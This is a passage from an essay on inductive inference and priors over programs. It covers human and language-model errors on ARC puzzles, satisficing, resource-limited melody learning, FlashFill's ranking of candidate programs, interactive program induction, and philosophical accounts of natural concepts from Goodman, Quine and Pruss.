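Only the last row contains alternative rules, which fit every example the person saw but fail on the new grid. In the other 98% of cases, the program contradicted at least one example, even though the examples stayed on the screen. Most of these errors therefore seem to have come from ignoring evidence, and very few from ambiguity, so a better preference among consistent programs would not have helped much.

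This partly reflects how ARC works. The puzzles' designers chose examples to make the intended rule clear, so few sensible alternatives fit them. Examples not chosen this way would probably lead to more errors of the last kind. The 77.4% probably also includes people who had a better rule than their program suggests. Some may have found the right rule but left out a step on the new grid. The method also looks only for a program that gives the person's answer, so it may have found one that fits none of the examples even when the person had in mind one that fits them.

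In 36% of the errors that fit some examples, the program reproduced the first example or an unbroken run starting from it, while in 16% it reproduced the last example or an unbroken run ending with it. We would expect this if people form a rule from the first example or two and don't check the rest carefully. But the designers may also have put the simpler examples first, in which case a rule that ignored a later complication would still fit the early ones.

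LeGris and colleagues also had a language model sort the errors by type, using the puzzles that had human-written programs. In 45% of errors, the person seemed to have the right operation but based it on the wrong feature, such as "rightmost" instead of "odd one out". In 12%, some steps were missing. In another 11%, the person applied the wrong operation to the right things, and 22% didn't fit any category. These figures are rough, since the whole procedure correctly categorized only 76% of the deliberately altered programs.

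### Machines make similar errors, and fewer of them with more effort

LeGris and colleagues applied the same method to two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. GPT-OSS-120B has a setting that controls how much it reasons. Each model made ten attempts at each of the 400 puzzles that had human-written programs.

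| Model | Answers that were right | Extra shortening of error programs, compared with controls | Errors that fit some examples | Errors that fit all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25% | 29.3 points | 14.7% | 1.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51% | 23.3 points | 19.6% | 1.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 18.6 points | 33.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 11.9 points | 33.6% | 7.3% |

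The third column covers only the 56 puzzles on which people and every version of the models made an error that the method could explain. Without this restriction, differences in puzzle difficulty could distort the comparison, because a better solver fails mostly on harder puzzles. People got 60% right on their first attempt.

With more reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-120B made fewer errors, and the remaining ones came from less simplified rules that fit more of the examples. The share of errors from true alternative rules, which fit every example but differ from the intended rule, rose from about 1% to nearly 7%. As a learner gets better at using the evidence, a larger share of its errors comes from choosing the wrong one of several rules that fit, so the choice of prior probably matters more for strong learners than for weak ones. Even with more reasoning effort, though, most of the model's errors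 contradicted an example.

The models tended to find the same puzzles hard (correlations of 0.49 to 0.82 between models), but the match with people was weak (0.30 to 0.34). Extra arithmetic, such as doubling a number, appeared in 10 to 16% of the models' errors, compared with about 5% of people's.

### Stopping at "good enough"

LeGris and colleagues think their results point to satisficing, or accepting the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. A solver with limited time would tend to find simple rules first, check them against an example or two, and stop.

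Another explanation is that learners have a strong prior for simple rules and keep a simple rule even when they have thought of a better one. Results from GPT-OSS-120B give some reason to favour the first explanation. The model uses the same network at every effort setting, so its prior should be much the same, yet its errors became less simplified when it reasoned for longer. This isn't conclusive, since the effort setting could change more than the amount of search.

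People's errors also depend on the order of the examples. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people saw members of an unknown set of numbers one at a time. After 30, 31 and 33, people tended to think of "numbers around 30", and they kept this idea when 24, 21, 36 and 39 followed. When 31 came second to last instead, they settled on "multiples of three" and disregarded the 31. The seven numbers were the same in both cases, so a purely Bayesian learner would reach the same final answer. The early numbers had a stronger effect when people had to memorise other numbers at the same time, which suggests that limited mental resources contribute to the effect.

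Piriyakulkij and colleagues reproduced these effects with a program that keeps a few hypotheses, each a short English description with some computer code, and uses a language model to revise them whenever a new example arrives. They also tested the program on the list rules, including 150 harder ones. With five proposals at a time, it predicted which rules people would find hard far better than Rule and colleagues' search did with 500,000.

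The five proposals come from a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing, so they aren't random, and training had in effect already done much of the search. More search didn't always make the program more like a person, though. In a game where players work out a hidden rule by building shapes and asking whether each one obeys it, the program's match with people first improved and then got worse as it did more computing.

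### Paying for memory, and for search

In *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026) distinguish limits on memory, which restrict how long a program a learner can store, from limits on computation, which restrict how many programs it can try. To study both limits, they had people learn melodies note by note, recall them, and then continue them.

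In their model, a learner tries to find the program π that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = d(X, \hat{X}) + \beta\,R(\pi)$$

In the sum d + βR, d is the number of notes in the melody X that differ from the program's output X̂, R is the program's description length, and β sets how much each bit of memory adds. Suppose the melody is D, E, F, B. The program "go up three steps from D" gives D, E, F, G, which has one wrong note. If β is 0.1 and getting the last note right takes 12 more bits, the correction adds 1.2 to the sum and subtracts only 1. A learner that minimises the sum will therefore remember the melody wrongly, however long it searches.

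The learner also has limited computation, so it can try only some programs and revise only part of what it has already settled on. If the melody continues with three more Bs, a learner that can still revise its earlier choices may switch to "go up two steps from D, then repeat B four times", but one that can't has to keep the mistaken G.

People's recall errors were systematic simplifications, as the model predicts. People also reacted more slowly at notes where the model would start a new part of the program, as if they had finished one unit and had to find the next.

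These two limits explain why learners simplify, but what counts as simple changes with experience. In Zhou and colleagues' model, the learner keeps a library of pieces of program that it has already used. One part of the library covers the current melody and another carries over from earlier ones. The weight of a piece π is proportional to

$$n_{\text{loc}}(\pi) + \alpha_{\text{loc}}\,n_{\text{glob}}(\pi) + \alpha_{\text{loc}}\,\alpha_{\text{glob}}\,H(\pi)$$

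The first two terms count how often the learner has used the piece in this melody and in earlier ones. H is the piece's probability in the basic language, and the α's control how readily the learner looks beyond the current melody. Suppose both α's are 1 and two pieces each have an H of 0.001. If the learner has used the first piece three times in this melody and never used the second, their weights are 3.001 and 0.001. The first is then about 3,000 times as likely, so its description is more than 11 bits shorter. It is also easier to find, because the learner tends to try familiar pieces first.

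The same thing happened when we added the symbol R to the formula language, except that here the learner adds the symbols through experience. Two people who have heard the same melodies in different orders may find different rules simple. Models with both kinds of library predicted people's recall and their continuations of melodies better than models with one library or none.

Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, tested whether people build a library only from what was useful before or also plan ahead. Sixty people built a series of geometric patterns from simple shapes and could save any intermediate pattern for later use. For half of them, each pattern extended an earlier one. For the others, the patterns came in groups of four that shared a hidden part, so someone who spotted that part could predict what would be useful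 next.

People's choices of what to save reflected this hidden structure. Those choices weren't explained by methods that save whatever would best shorten past solutions, or by a language model that chose natural-looking patterns. So people seem to build their language partly for the problems they expect. That should help them find the right rule if those problems come up, and mislead them if the problems change.

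### Explanations that fit but aren't the simplest

Wrong answers to ARC puzzles tend to come from rules that are too simple. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) found language models making nearly the opposite mistake. They gave the models small invented worlds, with facts such as "each rompus is a dalpist" and "Amy is a rompus", and some observations to explain. The invented words prevent a model from relying on facts about real animals.

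Suppose we know that rats and squirrels are rodents, and we observe that some rats and some squirrels are mammals. "All rodents are mammals" explains every observation. "All rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals" together explain the same observations, but they are two hypotheses instead of one. Sun and Saparov call an answer weakly correct if it explains every observation, and strongly correct if it also matches the simplest explanation, which they used to create the problem.

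Another score measures how economical an answer is. It is the average number of times the answer's hypotheses help explain an observation, divided by the same average for the simplest explanation. In one example, the simplest explanation has three hypotheses, each used three times, for an average of 3. A rival answer has five hypotheses, used ten times in total, for an average of 2, so its score is 2/3. When three human judges chose the best of three explanations for 100 problems, this score matched the majority's choice 79% of the time, while a measure based on length alone matched it 51% of the time.

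When the world had one level of categories and only one hypothesis was missing, every model in the main test gave the simplest explanation of all the observations in over 80% of its answers. Accuracy fell as the worlds grew. The largest worlds had four levels and averaged 47 known facts, 20 observations and between six and seven missing hypotheses. In these worlds, every model explained all the observations in at least 20% of problems but hardly ever gave the simplest explanation.

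Stronger reasoning models narrowed the gap but did not close it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and o3 explained the observations in nearly every problem with the smaller worlds, but gave the simplest explanation noticeably less often. Common faults included adding hypotheses that the others made unnecessary and repeating an observation as its own explanation. Such a repetition is trivially valid, much like a program that lists the examples.

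Strong correctness measures whether an answer fits a preference for simplicity, not whether it is correct in general. An answer that says only that rats and squirrels are mammals makes no claim about other rodents, which may be wise in the real world. It counts as a failure here because Sun and Saparov created the observations from the more general hypothesis.

Satisficing could explain both this result and the ARC errors. In an ARC puzzle, the easiest rule to find is often one that skips a complication. In Sun and Saparov's problems, explaining the observations one at a time is easier than finding one hypothesis that covers them all, so stopping early leads to a longer answer. If so, these learners share a preference for answers that are easy to find, which are often but not always short.

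### Right answers from unintended rules

A wrong rule can also give the right answer, and a study of errors won't detect it. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three reasoning models to solve puzzles from ConceptARC and state their rules. ConceptARC is a set of 480 easier puzzles based on 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". The researchers judged by hand whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fit the examples, or one that didn't fit.

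OpenAI's o3 got 76% of the answers right when it received the grids as text, slightly more than the 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, as did about 27% of those from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 19% of those from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, compared with about 7% for people.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule fits all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to pick the second smallest of the numbers that occur least often, which happened to give the right colour.

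Gemini's rule would seem very odd to someone looking at coloured shapes, as the people were, but the model received each colour as a digit from 0 to 9. Sorting by digit is a short and natural operation on text, just as "grue" is a basic word in the language that has it. Some of the difference between people and models may therefore come from the form of the puzzle. Beger and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people given digits would take the same shortcuts.

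The comparison has two other limits. For about 19% of people's right answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify, so their true rate of unintended rules could be higher than 7%. A model may also not have used the rule it stated, although its answer followed from that rule in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked. The models also weren't very consistent. When each one attempted 48 of the puzzles three times, its rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases.

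When the models received pictures instead of text, their answers became much worse, but the rules they stated worsened less. Using computer code, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but gave the right answer for only 29%, so a score based on answers alone would underestimate how often it found the rule.

These unintended rules all describe the examples correctly, but they are not what the puzzle's author had in mind. To recover the intended rule, a learner needs the author's concepts as well as a rule that fits.

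The strongest models now solve nearly all of the original ARC puzzles, so a single correct answer is little evidence of how widely a model's inferred rule applies. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) made 1,600 new ConceptARC-style puzzles, each with three examples and ten new grids to solve instead of one or a few, and tested recent open-weight models on them. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids, but no model solved all ten grids for more than 24% of the puzzles.

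If a model either knew a puzzle's complete rule and applied it without error or got every grid wrong, a score of 63% on single grids would mean solving all ten grids for 63% of the puzzles. If it had an independent 63% chance on each grid, it would solve all ten for only about 1% of the puzzles. The actual figure lies between the two. The models probably found a reliable rule for some puzzles. For many others, they probably had a rule that worked on only some grids, or had the right rule but applied it unreliably. A test with one new grid per puzzle would have counted many of these partial successes as solutions.

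## Human concepts as a guide to the right program

Preferring programs built from concepts that people find natural often leads to the same choice as preferring simple programs, because languages tend to have short words for common ideas. But a short program can still be hard for people to grasp.

Randall Munroe drew an extreme case in the webcomic xkcd. A caller asks a man how to get to his house from Lexington. The man says to start from the driveway and take every left turn except those onto a prime-numbered highway or a street named after a president. According to the caption, he worries that people will forget a long list of steps, so he tries to put directions "in minimal form".

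The Explain xkcd fan page for the comic *Kolmogorov Directions* points out that the caller probably doesn't know all the presidents and can't work out prime numbers mentally. A driver who saw a sign for Highway 221 would have to notice that 221 is 13 times 17, so it isn't prime. An ordinary list of turns is longer, but the driver can follow it one step at a time. The page adds that the shortest directions for most routes would probably be a general maze-solving method. Such a method eventually reaches every place, but it might send someone driving between two American cities through all of Canada first.

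"Left", "prime number" and "president" are familiar concepts. The man's rule seems unnatural because nobody expects prime numbers or presidents to have anything to do with where he lives. So whether people find a program natural also depends on how its concepts fit together.

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, tested whether people find shorter rules more convincing. They paid 390 people to compare pairs of machine-learned rules about mushrooms, films, traffic accidents and the quality of life in cities. The two rules in a pair usually covered a similar number of cases but differed in length. The nearly 3,000 answers showed no general preference for shorter rules, and in two of the four topics people slightly preferred longer ones. Participants judged only how plausible each rule sounded, so the results don't show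 which rules were correct.

Fürnkranz and colleagues also mention the rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. It is short and easy to apply, but it doesn't fit with anything else people know about the weather.

### Words with a record

The philosophical case for human concepts goes back to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about green and grue. Goodman's solution was to prefer hypotheses whose words are well entrenched, meaning that people have often used those words, or other words for the same things, to predict new cases from old ones. People have done this many times with "green" and never with "grue". So when the hypothesis that all emeralds are green conflicts with the hypothesis that they are all grue, we should drop the one about grue.

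A learner could turn entrenchment into a prior by counting the predictions people have made with each word, much as Zhou and colleagues' model counts the pieces of melody it has already used. Suppose each word's weight is one plus that count. If people have made 1,023 predictions with "green" and none with "grue", the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of green, which has the same effect as making the green hypothesis ten bits shorter.

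New words have no record of their own, but Goodman allowed them to inherit some entrenchment from related words. For example, the name of a newly discovered chemical element could benefit from the long record of "element".

Entrenchment describes how people choose, but it gives little reason to think they choose correctly. Every emerald that people have rightly called green was also grue, so a community that had always spoken of grue would have been right just as often. Goodman thought it didn't matter for this purpose why some categories had become entrenched. On this view, categories are right because they are entrenched, and we don't need to show that they match divisions in nature. That is a reasonable account of which inductions people accept as valid, but it is less helpful for predicting the colour of the next emerald.

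### An inherited sense of similarity

The philosopher W. V. Quine looked for an explanation of why human categories work as well as they do. Quine's essay *Natural Kinds* (1969) starts from the observation that people generalise from one thing to others that seem similar, and that they must be born with some sense of similarity. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine presumes that this sense comes from natural selection, insofar as it fits the regularities of nature well enough to give us reasonable success. The argument is roughly:

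1. Animals expect things that seem similar to behave in similar ways.
2. Animals whose sense of similarity didn't match the world made worse predictions, so they left fewer descendants.
3. So the sense of similarity that people inherited probably matches the world, at least in matters that affected survival.

The restriction in the conclusion leaves out a lot. An animal that sorts berries by colour may avoid poison, but good guesses about atoms, or about the number of regions in a circle, didn't help our ancestors survive. The inherited sense can also mislead people about animals. A whale looks like a fish, so someone who had dissected a few fish might expect a whale to have gills, but it has lungs.

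Quine accepted that the sense of similarity people are born with is only a starting point. It changes as they grow up, and scientists eventually develop standards of similarity based on their theories. This is how biologists came to group whales with cows and bats instead of sharks.

Evolution doesn't solve the puzzle of grue either. Selection acts only on what has already happened, and an animal that treated grue things as similar would have done just as well so far. The evolutionary argument therefore works only if the regularities we describe with our present concepts continue. Quine was content to assume this, because he didn't think philosophy could justify induction from a standpoint outside science.

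### A prior written in a human language

The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2026), in *Algorithmic priors and human nature*, suggests putting human concepts into the prior. Pruss begins with a relative of Solomonoff's prior. We choose a language, generate random strings of symbols in it, and keep only those that describe exactly one situation. A situation's probability is the chance that a string kept this way describes it. Situations with short descriptions get high probabilities, so it is much more likely that all ravens have the same colour than that their colours vary without a pattern.

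These probabilities depend on the language. Ideally, its basic words would match the real divisions in nature, or "cut nature at the joints", but we don't know which language does this. Pruss argues that this is more than a practical problem, because one of the main purposes of inductive reasoning is to discover which concepts match nature. If the right prior already contained those concepts, we would need to know much of what induction is meant to discover before we started.

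We can't allow just any language, though. If we used a language where only fairies have short descriptions, we would begin with a very strong belief in fairies. Pruss therefore proposes a language that fits our nature as communicators, which in practice means starting with something like an ordinary human language.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues already use a prior of this kind. Their program gives more weight to rules with short English descriptions, and it predicted people's guesses well. This is evidence that such a prior resembles people's own, but not that it leads to the truth about nature.

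Pruss gives two reasons why it might. One is that human nature may require a measure of trust in human nature. People plausibly do need some such trust, because someone who distrusted all human concepts couldn't state the evidence against them. But needing to trust these concepts doesn't make them reliable. It also doesn't determine how much we should trust them, such as whether a description that is ten bits shorter in English should get odds of 1,024 to 1.

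The other reason is that a good God who loves the truth would have given people a nature they could trust. This argument helps only those who believe in such a God, and they still have to explain why some very natural ideas, such as that the Sun goes round the Earth, turned out to be false. They might say God ensured only that people could eventually find the truth, but then the argument gives no reason to trust a human prior after five examples. Quine's argument could replace the religious one, but it covers only the kinds of things that affected our ancestors' survival.

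Pruss also raises the problem of new scientific concepts. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn distinguished ordinary science, which works within an accepted set of concepts, from revolutions, which change them. A revolutionary theory may be impossible to state in the old language, or take so long to state that it seems less plausible than it is. Pruss notes that much of the point of a revolution is to create a language in which the world has a simpler description.

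If the old language can define the new concept, a prior written in a human language would delay this kind of revolution but not prevent it. Suppose the definition takes 200 bits and the concept saves 15 bits for each observation it describes. After 14 observations it has saved 210 bits, so the new theory gives the shorter total description even in the old language. A learner with only five observations would keep the old concepts.

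If the old language can't define the concept at all, the new theory has a prior weight of zero, and no evidence can raise it. This is probably rare for ordinary human languages, at least when people can add mathematics to them, because scientists manage to explain new concepts to students.

### Programs that people have in mind

These doubts matter much less when the target is a program that someone has in mind. A spreadsheet user can only intend a program made from concepts they have, so a prior that favours human concepts matches the process that produced the target, whether or not those concepts match nature. The prior can still fail if the user thinks differently from most people.

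Microsoft's FlashFill, a feature that first appeared in Excel 2013, relies on this. A user types the desired result for one or two rows, and FlashFill infers a program and fills in the rest of the column. Sumit Gulwani described the method in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets using Input-Output Examples* (2011). In outline, it works as follows:

1. Use a small language whose programs can copy pieces of the input, write fixed text, and join pieces together.
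2. For each example, find all the programs in this language that turn the input into the output.
3. Keep only the programs that fit every example.
4. Score the remaining programs with a ranking function, and run the one with the highest score.

More than 10²⁰ programs can fit the examples, so the computer stores the parts that programs share instead of listing every program. For example, if a program has three parts with 100 options each, 300 stored options represent a million programs. *Quantitative Programming by Examples* (2019) defines a ranking function as one that gives a positive number to every program and every part of a program. Designers usually tune it to pick the program most likely to do what a user would expect on new data.

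Gulwani's first ranking function was hand-made and based on Occam's razor. *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) describes three tasks from Excel users that show why ranking by program size isn't enough. The table gives a wrong rule for each task.

| The user's example | A wrong rule that fits | What it does to another row |
|---|---|---|
| Roger → Mr. Roger | Write "M", the last letter of the name, a full stop and the name | Simon → Mn. Simon |
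| Mark Sipser → M.Sipser | Write "M." and then the last name | Louis Johnson → M.Johnson |
| 243 Flyer Dr,Cambridge, MA 02145 → Cambridge | Take the third word, not counting numbers | 512 Wir Ave,Los Angeles, CA 78911 → Los |

FlashFill finds more than ten million programs that fit the example about Roger. The right ones write the "r" as fixed text. But in the second task, the right program copies the "M" from the input, so neither a general preference for fixed text nor one for copying would work on both tasks. People see the difference immediately, because they know that "Mr." is a title and "M." is an initial.

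Singh and Gulwani's ranking function helps a computer make similar distinctions. Its features include the length of the copied piece, whether the characters next to it are fixed text, whether the piece is a capital letter, and how often a pattern such as "the first capital letter" comes up in practice. The function multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. A learning algorithm sets the weights using tasks with known answers.

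The algorithm only needs to rank one correct program first, because any correct program will fill in the column properly. If three correct programs score 9, 4 and 2, and the best incorrect program scores 7, the ranking has succeeded even though two correct programs are below an incorrect one.

On more than 175 tasks from Excel's product team and help forums, FlashFill needed an average of 4.17 examples with the hand-made ranking and 1.48 with the learned one. The learned ranking needed only one example for 74% of the tasks. This is strong evidence that knowing what users want helps more than counting the parts of a program, but the experiment tested only one measure of simplicity, and a ranking learned from Excel tasks might do worse for people with other habits. Every prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language, so we could also say that Singh and Gulwani found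 a better language for measuring length.

### Putting shared concepts into the language

A designer can also favour human concepts by choosing which operations the language contains. Solar-Lezama describes a small language for lists, in which programs can sort a list, cut it, join two lists, and call themselves on a shorter list, among other things. The user wants to reverse lists and gives one example, which turns the numbers 1 to 8 into 8 to 1. The shortest program in this language that fits the example is the correct one. It reverses everything after the first number, then puts the first number at the end.

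If the designer added an operation that sorts numbers from largest to smallest, it would fit the example in one step, but it would turn 3, 1, 2 into 3, 2, 1 instead of 2, 1, 3. The shortest program in the original language is correct partly because that language lacks this operation. Solar-Lezama notes that even a carefully designed language usually leaves some ambiguity, so the system must still rank the programs.

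François Chollet used shared concepts in a similar way when designing the ARC puzzles, which *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) introduced. He wanted to compare how well people and machines learn something new, which is difficult if one side already knows more about the subject. The puzzles therefore avoid language and school knowledge and rely on what developmental psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke call core knowledge, a small set of concepts that people have at birth or acquire very early.

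For ARC, Chollet's list starts with objects, which hold together, continue to exist when hidden, and affect each other through contact. It also includes goals, counting and simple arithmetic, and basic geometry, such as symmetry and the difference between inside and outside.

A solver who has these concepts starts with a prior suited to the puzzles, so a few examples are often enough even though countless other rules fit them. In Beger and colleagues' study, Gemini broke ties by colour number. A solver who relied on core knowledge wouldn't do this, because core knowledge includes no order for colours.

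### Asking where the candidates disagree

A small language limits the programs that users can ask for. A language model can write programs in a general language such as Python instead. Because it has learned from a great deal of code and text written by people, it tends to propose programs that a person might write. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Robin Chan and Ryan Cotterell use the model's probabilities as a prior and ask the user questions to narrow down the options:

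1. Show the language model the examples and have it write many programs that might fit.
2. Choose a set of test inputs, and put programs in the same class if they give the same outputs on all of them.
3. Work out the weight of each class by adding up the weights of the programs in it.
4. Find the test input whose output is expected to be most informative, and ask the user for that output.
5. Discard every program that gives a different output. If the remaining sample is too small to be reliable, have the model write more programs using the new example.
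6. Stop when one class has more than half of the remaining weight, and return a program from it. Until then, repeat from step 4.

If one class has more than half of the weight at the start, the method stops without asking anything.

The expected information from asking about an input x, in bits, is

$$H(x) = -\sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\,\log_2 P(y \mid x)$$

where P(y | x) is the share of the weight held by programs that give the output y. It is zero if all the programs agree, and one bit if they are split evenly between two outputs.

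Suppose four rules fit the user's example about Cambridge, with the weights shown in the table.

| Possible question | Text between the first two commas (40%) | Text between the first and last commas (30%) | Third word (20%) | Fourth word or number (10%) | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Oak St,Boston, MA 02108 | Boston | Boston | Boston | Boston | 0 bits |
| 512 Wir Ave,Los Angeles, CA 78911 | Los Angeles | Los Angeles | Los | Los | 0.88 bits |
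| 9 Elm St,New York, NY 10001, USA | New York | New York, NY 10001 | New | New | 1.57 bits |

The New York address is the best one to ask about, because it separates the two comma rules from each other and from the rules that count words. An answer of "New York" leaves only one rule, while "New" leaves the two counting rules. In the second case, "third word" has two-thirds of the weight, so the method stops and returns it, even though the user might have meant "fourth word or number".

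Chan and Cotterell prove that if the user's answers are right and the computer has the exact weights, the method returns a wrong class if and only if some class with more prior weight than the target's class survives every question. The answers eliminate classes but don't change the ratios between the survivors' weights. So a wrong class that ends with more than half of the weight must have started with more than the target's class. Conversely, if a heavier class survives, the target's class can't have more than half.

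They also limit the number of questions. Suppose the target's class starts with a weight p of at most one half, and every answer is sure to provide at least γ bits. The number of questions is then at most

$$\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\gamma}\log_2\frac{1}{2p} \right\rfloor + 1$$

If p is one in a thousand and γ is 1, the limit is nine questions. In the experiments, questions chosen by this method guaranteed 0.70 to 0.99 bits on average, compared with 0.31 to 0.52 bits for questions chosen at random or for variety.

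Chan and Cotterell tested the method on CodeARC, a collection of 1,114 Python functions of 2 to 74 lines. The benchmark hides each function's name, so the model can't use it to guess what the function does. They used six fairly small open-weight language models, and each run could use up to 30 examples, including the starting ones. For comparison, the same models chose their own questions and decided when to stop. The table shows four of the twelve comparisons.

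| Language model | Starting examples | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the method | Examples used alone | Examples used with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | 10 | 11% | 33% | 21.4 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 15% | 23% | 19.5 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10 | 30% | 42% | 18.8 | 19.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 1 | 24% | 17% | 16.2 | 13.5 |

The method improved accuracy most for Olmo3-7B and saved the most examples for Qwen2.5-7B. It made Ministral-8B less accurate, whether the model started with one example or ten.

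Between 34% and 63% of the runs ended with the wrong program, partly because the models were overconfident. The class that started with the most weight was right far less often than its weight implied, so the method often settled on a wrong class too early. In another 13% to 49% of runs, the model wrote no program that fitted the examples. Better questions can't help if the right program isn't among the candidates. Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model, was the most accurate in every setting, so more capable models would probably fail this way less often.

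Chan and Cotterell point out that people may not find the benchmark's functions plausible as programs. The models' priors may be better or worse calibrated for programs that people do find plausible, but the experiments don't show which.

This way of measuring information also works for questions in plain English. Piriyakulkij and colleagues built a shopping assistant that asks whichever question should best narrow down the products a customer might want. It asked more informative questions than a language model without this method, and was more likely to find the product the customer preferred.

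Other systems, including Wrangler and SUGILITE, show the user what a program would do and ask for confirmation (*ValiAssist*, 2026). ValiAssist helps teachers correct the feedback that a language model writes on students' programs. When a teacher corrects one comment, the system infers when to make the same correction elsewhere. The inferred condition may depend on what a student's program means, which the computer can't check by exact rules, so the teacher looks through the cases where it applies.

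### Targets that nobody designed

This reason to favor familiar concepts doesn't apply when no person made the target. A language model asked to continue 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 will probably give far more weight to doubling than to the number of regions formed by drawing chords between points on a circle, because people write about doubling much more often, but how often they write about it doesn't affect the number of regions.

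Choosing informative questions can still help if an experiment answers them instead of the user. Counting the regions for six points would rule out doubling immediately. But the method would fail under the same condition, and the heavier wrong class would often be the more familiar rule. In science, the experiment that could eliminate that rule may also be too expensive, or nobody may have thought of it yet.

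Fürnkranz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people rated rules about why some cities have a better quality of life than others. A computer had found the rules by searching public data. People gave high ratings to "many events take place" and "has hosted the Summer Olympics", and low ratings to a rule that required at least one record made in the city and at least 22 companies or organisations. All of these rules separated the better cities from the worse ones well. The ratings may partly reflect sensible ideas about causes, since making a record is unlikely to improve a city much. But someone who only wanted to predict which cities score well could have rejected a useful rule because it sounded odd.

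Many targets are somewhere in between. People designed street addresses and tax forms, so rules about them tend to use human concepts even if nobody had the whole rule in mind. Core knowledge also suits many things nobody designed, as long as they resemble the objects infants see and handle. Most people expect a ball that rolls behind a sofa to come out on the other side, and it usually does. Unlike a ball, an electron doesn't follow a single path, and physicists had to develop concepts that few people find natural in order to predict what electrons do.

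## Explanations that posit a human-like mind

The idea of a person with wishes, beliefs and moods is among the most familiar people have, so explanations that posit such a person tend to sound simple. In the essay *Occam's Razor* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky repeats a joke by the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein, who offered "The lady down the street is a witch; she did it" as a very simple explanation for everything.

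Yudkowsky answers that the number of words in a sentence is a poor measure of complexity. The sentence about the witch is short only because the speaker and the listener already know what a witch is. They could agree to shorten it to "Fnord!", but somebody would first have to explain what "Fnord!" meant. Anger likewise seemed a simple cause of lightning to the Norse, who believed in the thunder god Thor, because nobody sees the brain circuits that produce anger. Thor is much easier to explain to a person than Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism. But a computer program that simulates Maxwell's equations is far easier to write than one that simulates a mind with emotions.

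The explanation "a witch did it" also predicts nothing, because it would fit any other ten digits as well as it fits 0101010101. Someone who wants to tell a friend which digits came up still has to list them, so mentioning the witch only makes the message longer.

A commenter objected that a witch would be more likely to produce a neat pattern than a jumble. Yudkowsky replied that the message would then contain both the accusation and the pattern, and we could leave out the accusation. The table shows this for 100 alternating digits, using made-up but plausible lengths.

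| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits for the digits, given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| The digits repeat "01" | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A witch made them repeat "01" (we write her mind from scratch) | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000,010 |
| A witch made them repeat "01" (we already have a program for a mind) | 20 | 10 | 30 |

### A mind that the learner already has

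The last row of the table comes from another objection in the comments. The Norse already knew about human beings, so their model of the world had to include angry agents anyway. Once a learner has a program for a mind in its library, it can refer to that program again in a few bits.

This makes a huge difference to the witch. Her explanation now beats chance by 70 bits, but it still loses to the plain repeating rule by 20 bits, or about a million to one. She could win only if positing her shortened the description of the digits by more than it cost to mention her. For example, she might write down 50 random-looking digits in advance and then have all of them come up. (We should then also consider that she had tampered with the machine, which takes a mind but no magic.)

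So the objection seems right about how much description the mind requires, but an explanation that uses Thor has to specify more than a mind. It also has to give him a home in the sky, the power to throw lightning, and a temper that flares up when there are dark clouds. As one commenter notes, we would have to specify a mind that wants the world to behave as if the laws of electricity held. The more exactly we want to predict lightning from Thor's wishes, the more physics we have to include in them.

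Another commenter defends the Norse more strongly, arguing that a prior based on the length of computer programs would have served them badly, because their own language reflected useful experience of their surroundings. Even the idea that giant animals cause earthquakes by moving underground would have been reasonable, since animals caused many of the things they saw. On this view, the problem with the thunder god theory is that it fails when people investigate it, not that it is complex. This is a fair defence of a learner with few observations, but with more observations the Thor theory would need more and more extra details.

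### Goals as short descriptions

In other cases, positing a mind does shorten the message. Suppose we watch somebody walk around a building laid out as a grid of 100 rooms. Each step goes in one of four directions, so listing 50 steps takes 100 bits. If every walk is the only shortest route to the kitchen, we can just name the kitchen, and naming one of 100 rooms takes about seven bits. A learner that can already work out shortest routes can reconstruct all the steps from that. It can also predict the person's route from a starting room it hasn't seen them use.

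The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting things the intentional stance, and defended it in a 1987 book of that title. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants given those beliefs. If we assume that a chess computer knows the rules and wants to win, for example, we can often guess its next move, at least when there is only one good one. Predicting the move from the physics of its circuits would be hopeless, and reading its code would take a long time. Dennett thought that having beliefs just means being reliably predictable in this way in many situations, so there was no further question about whether the beliefs were really there.

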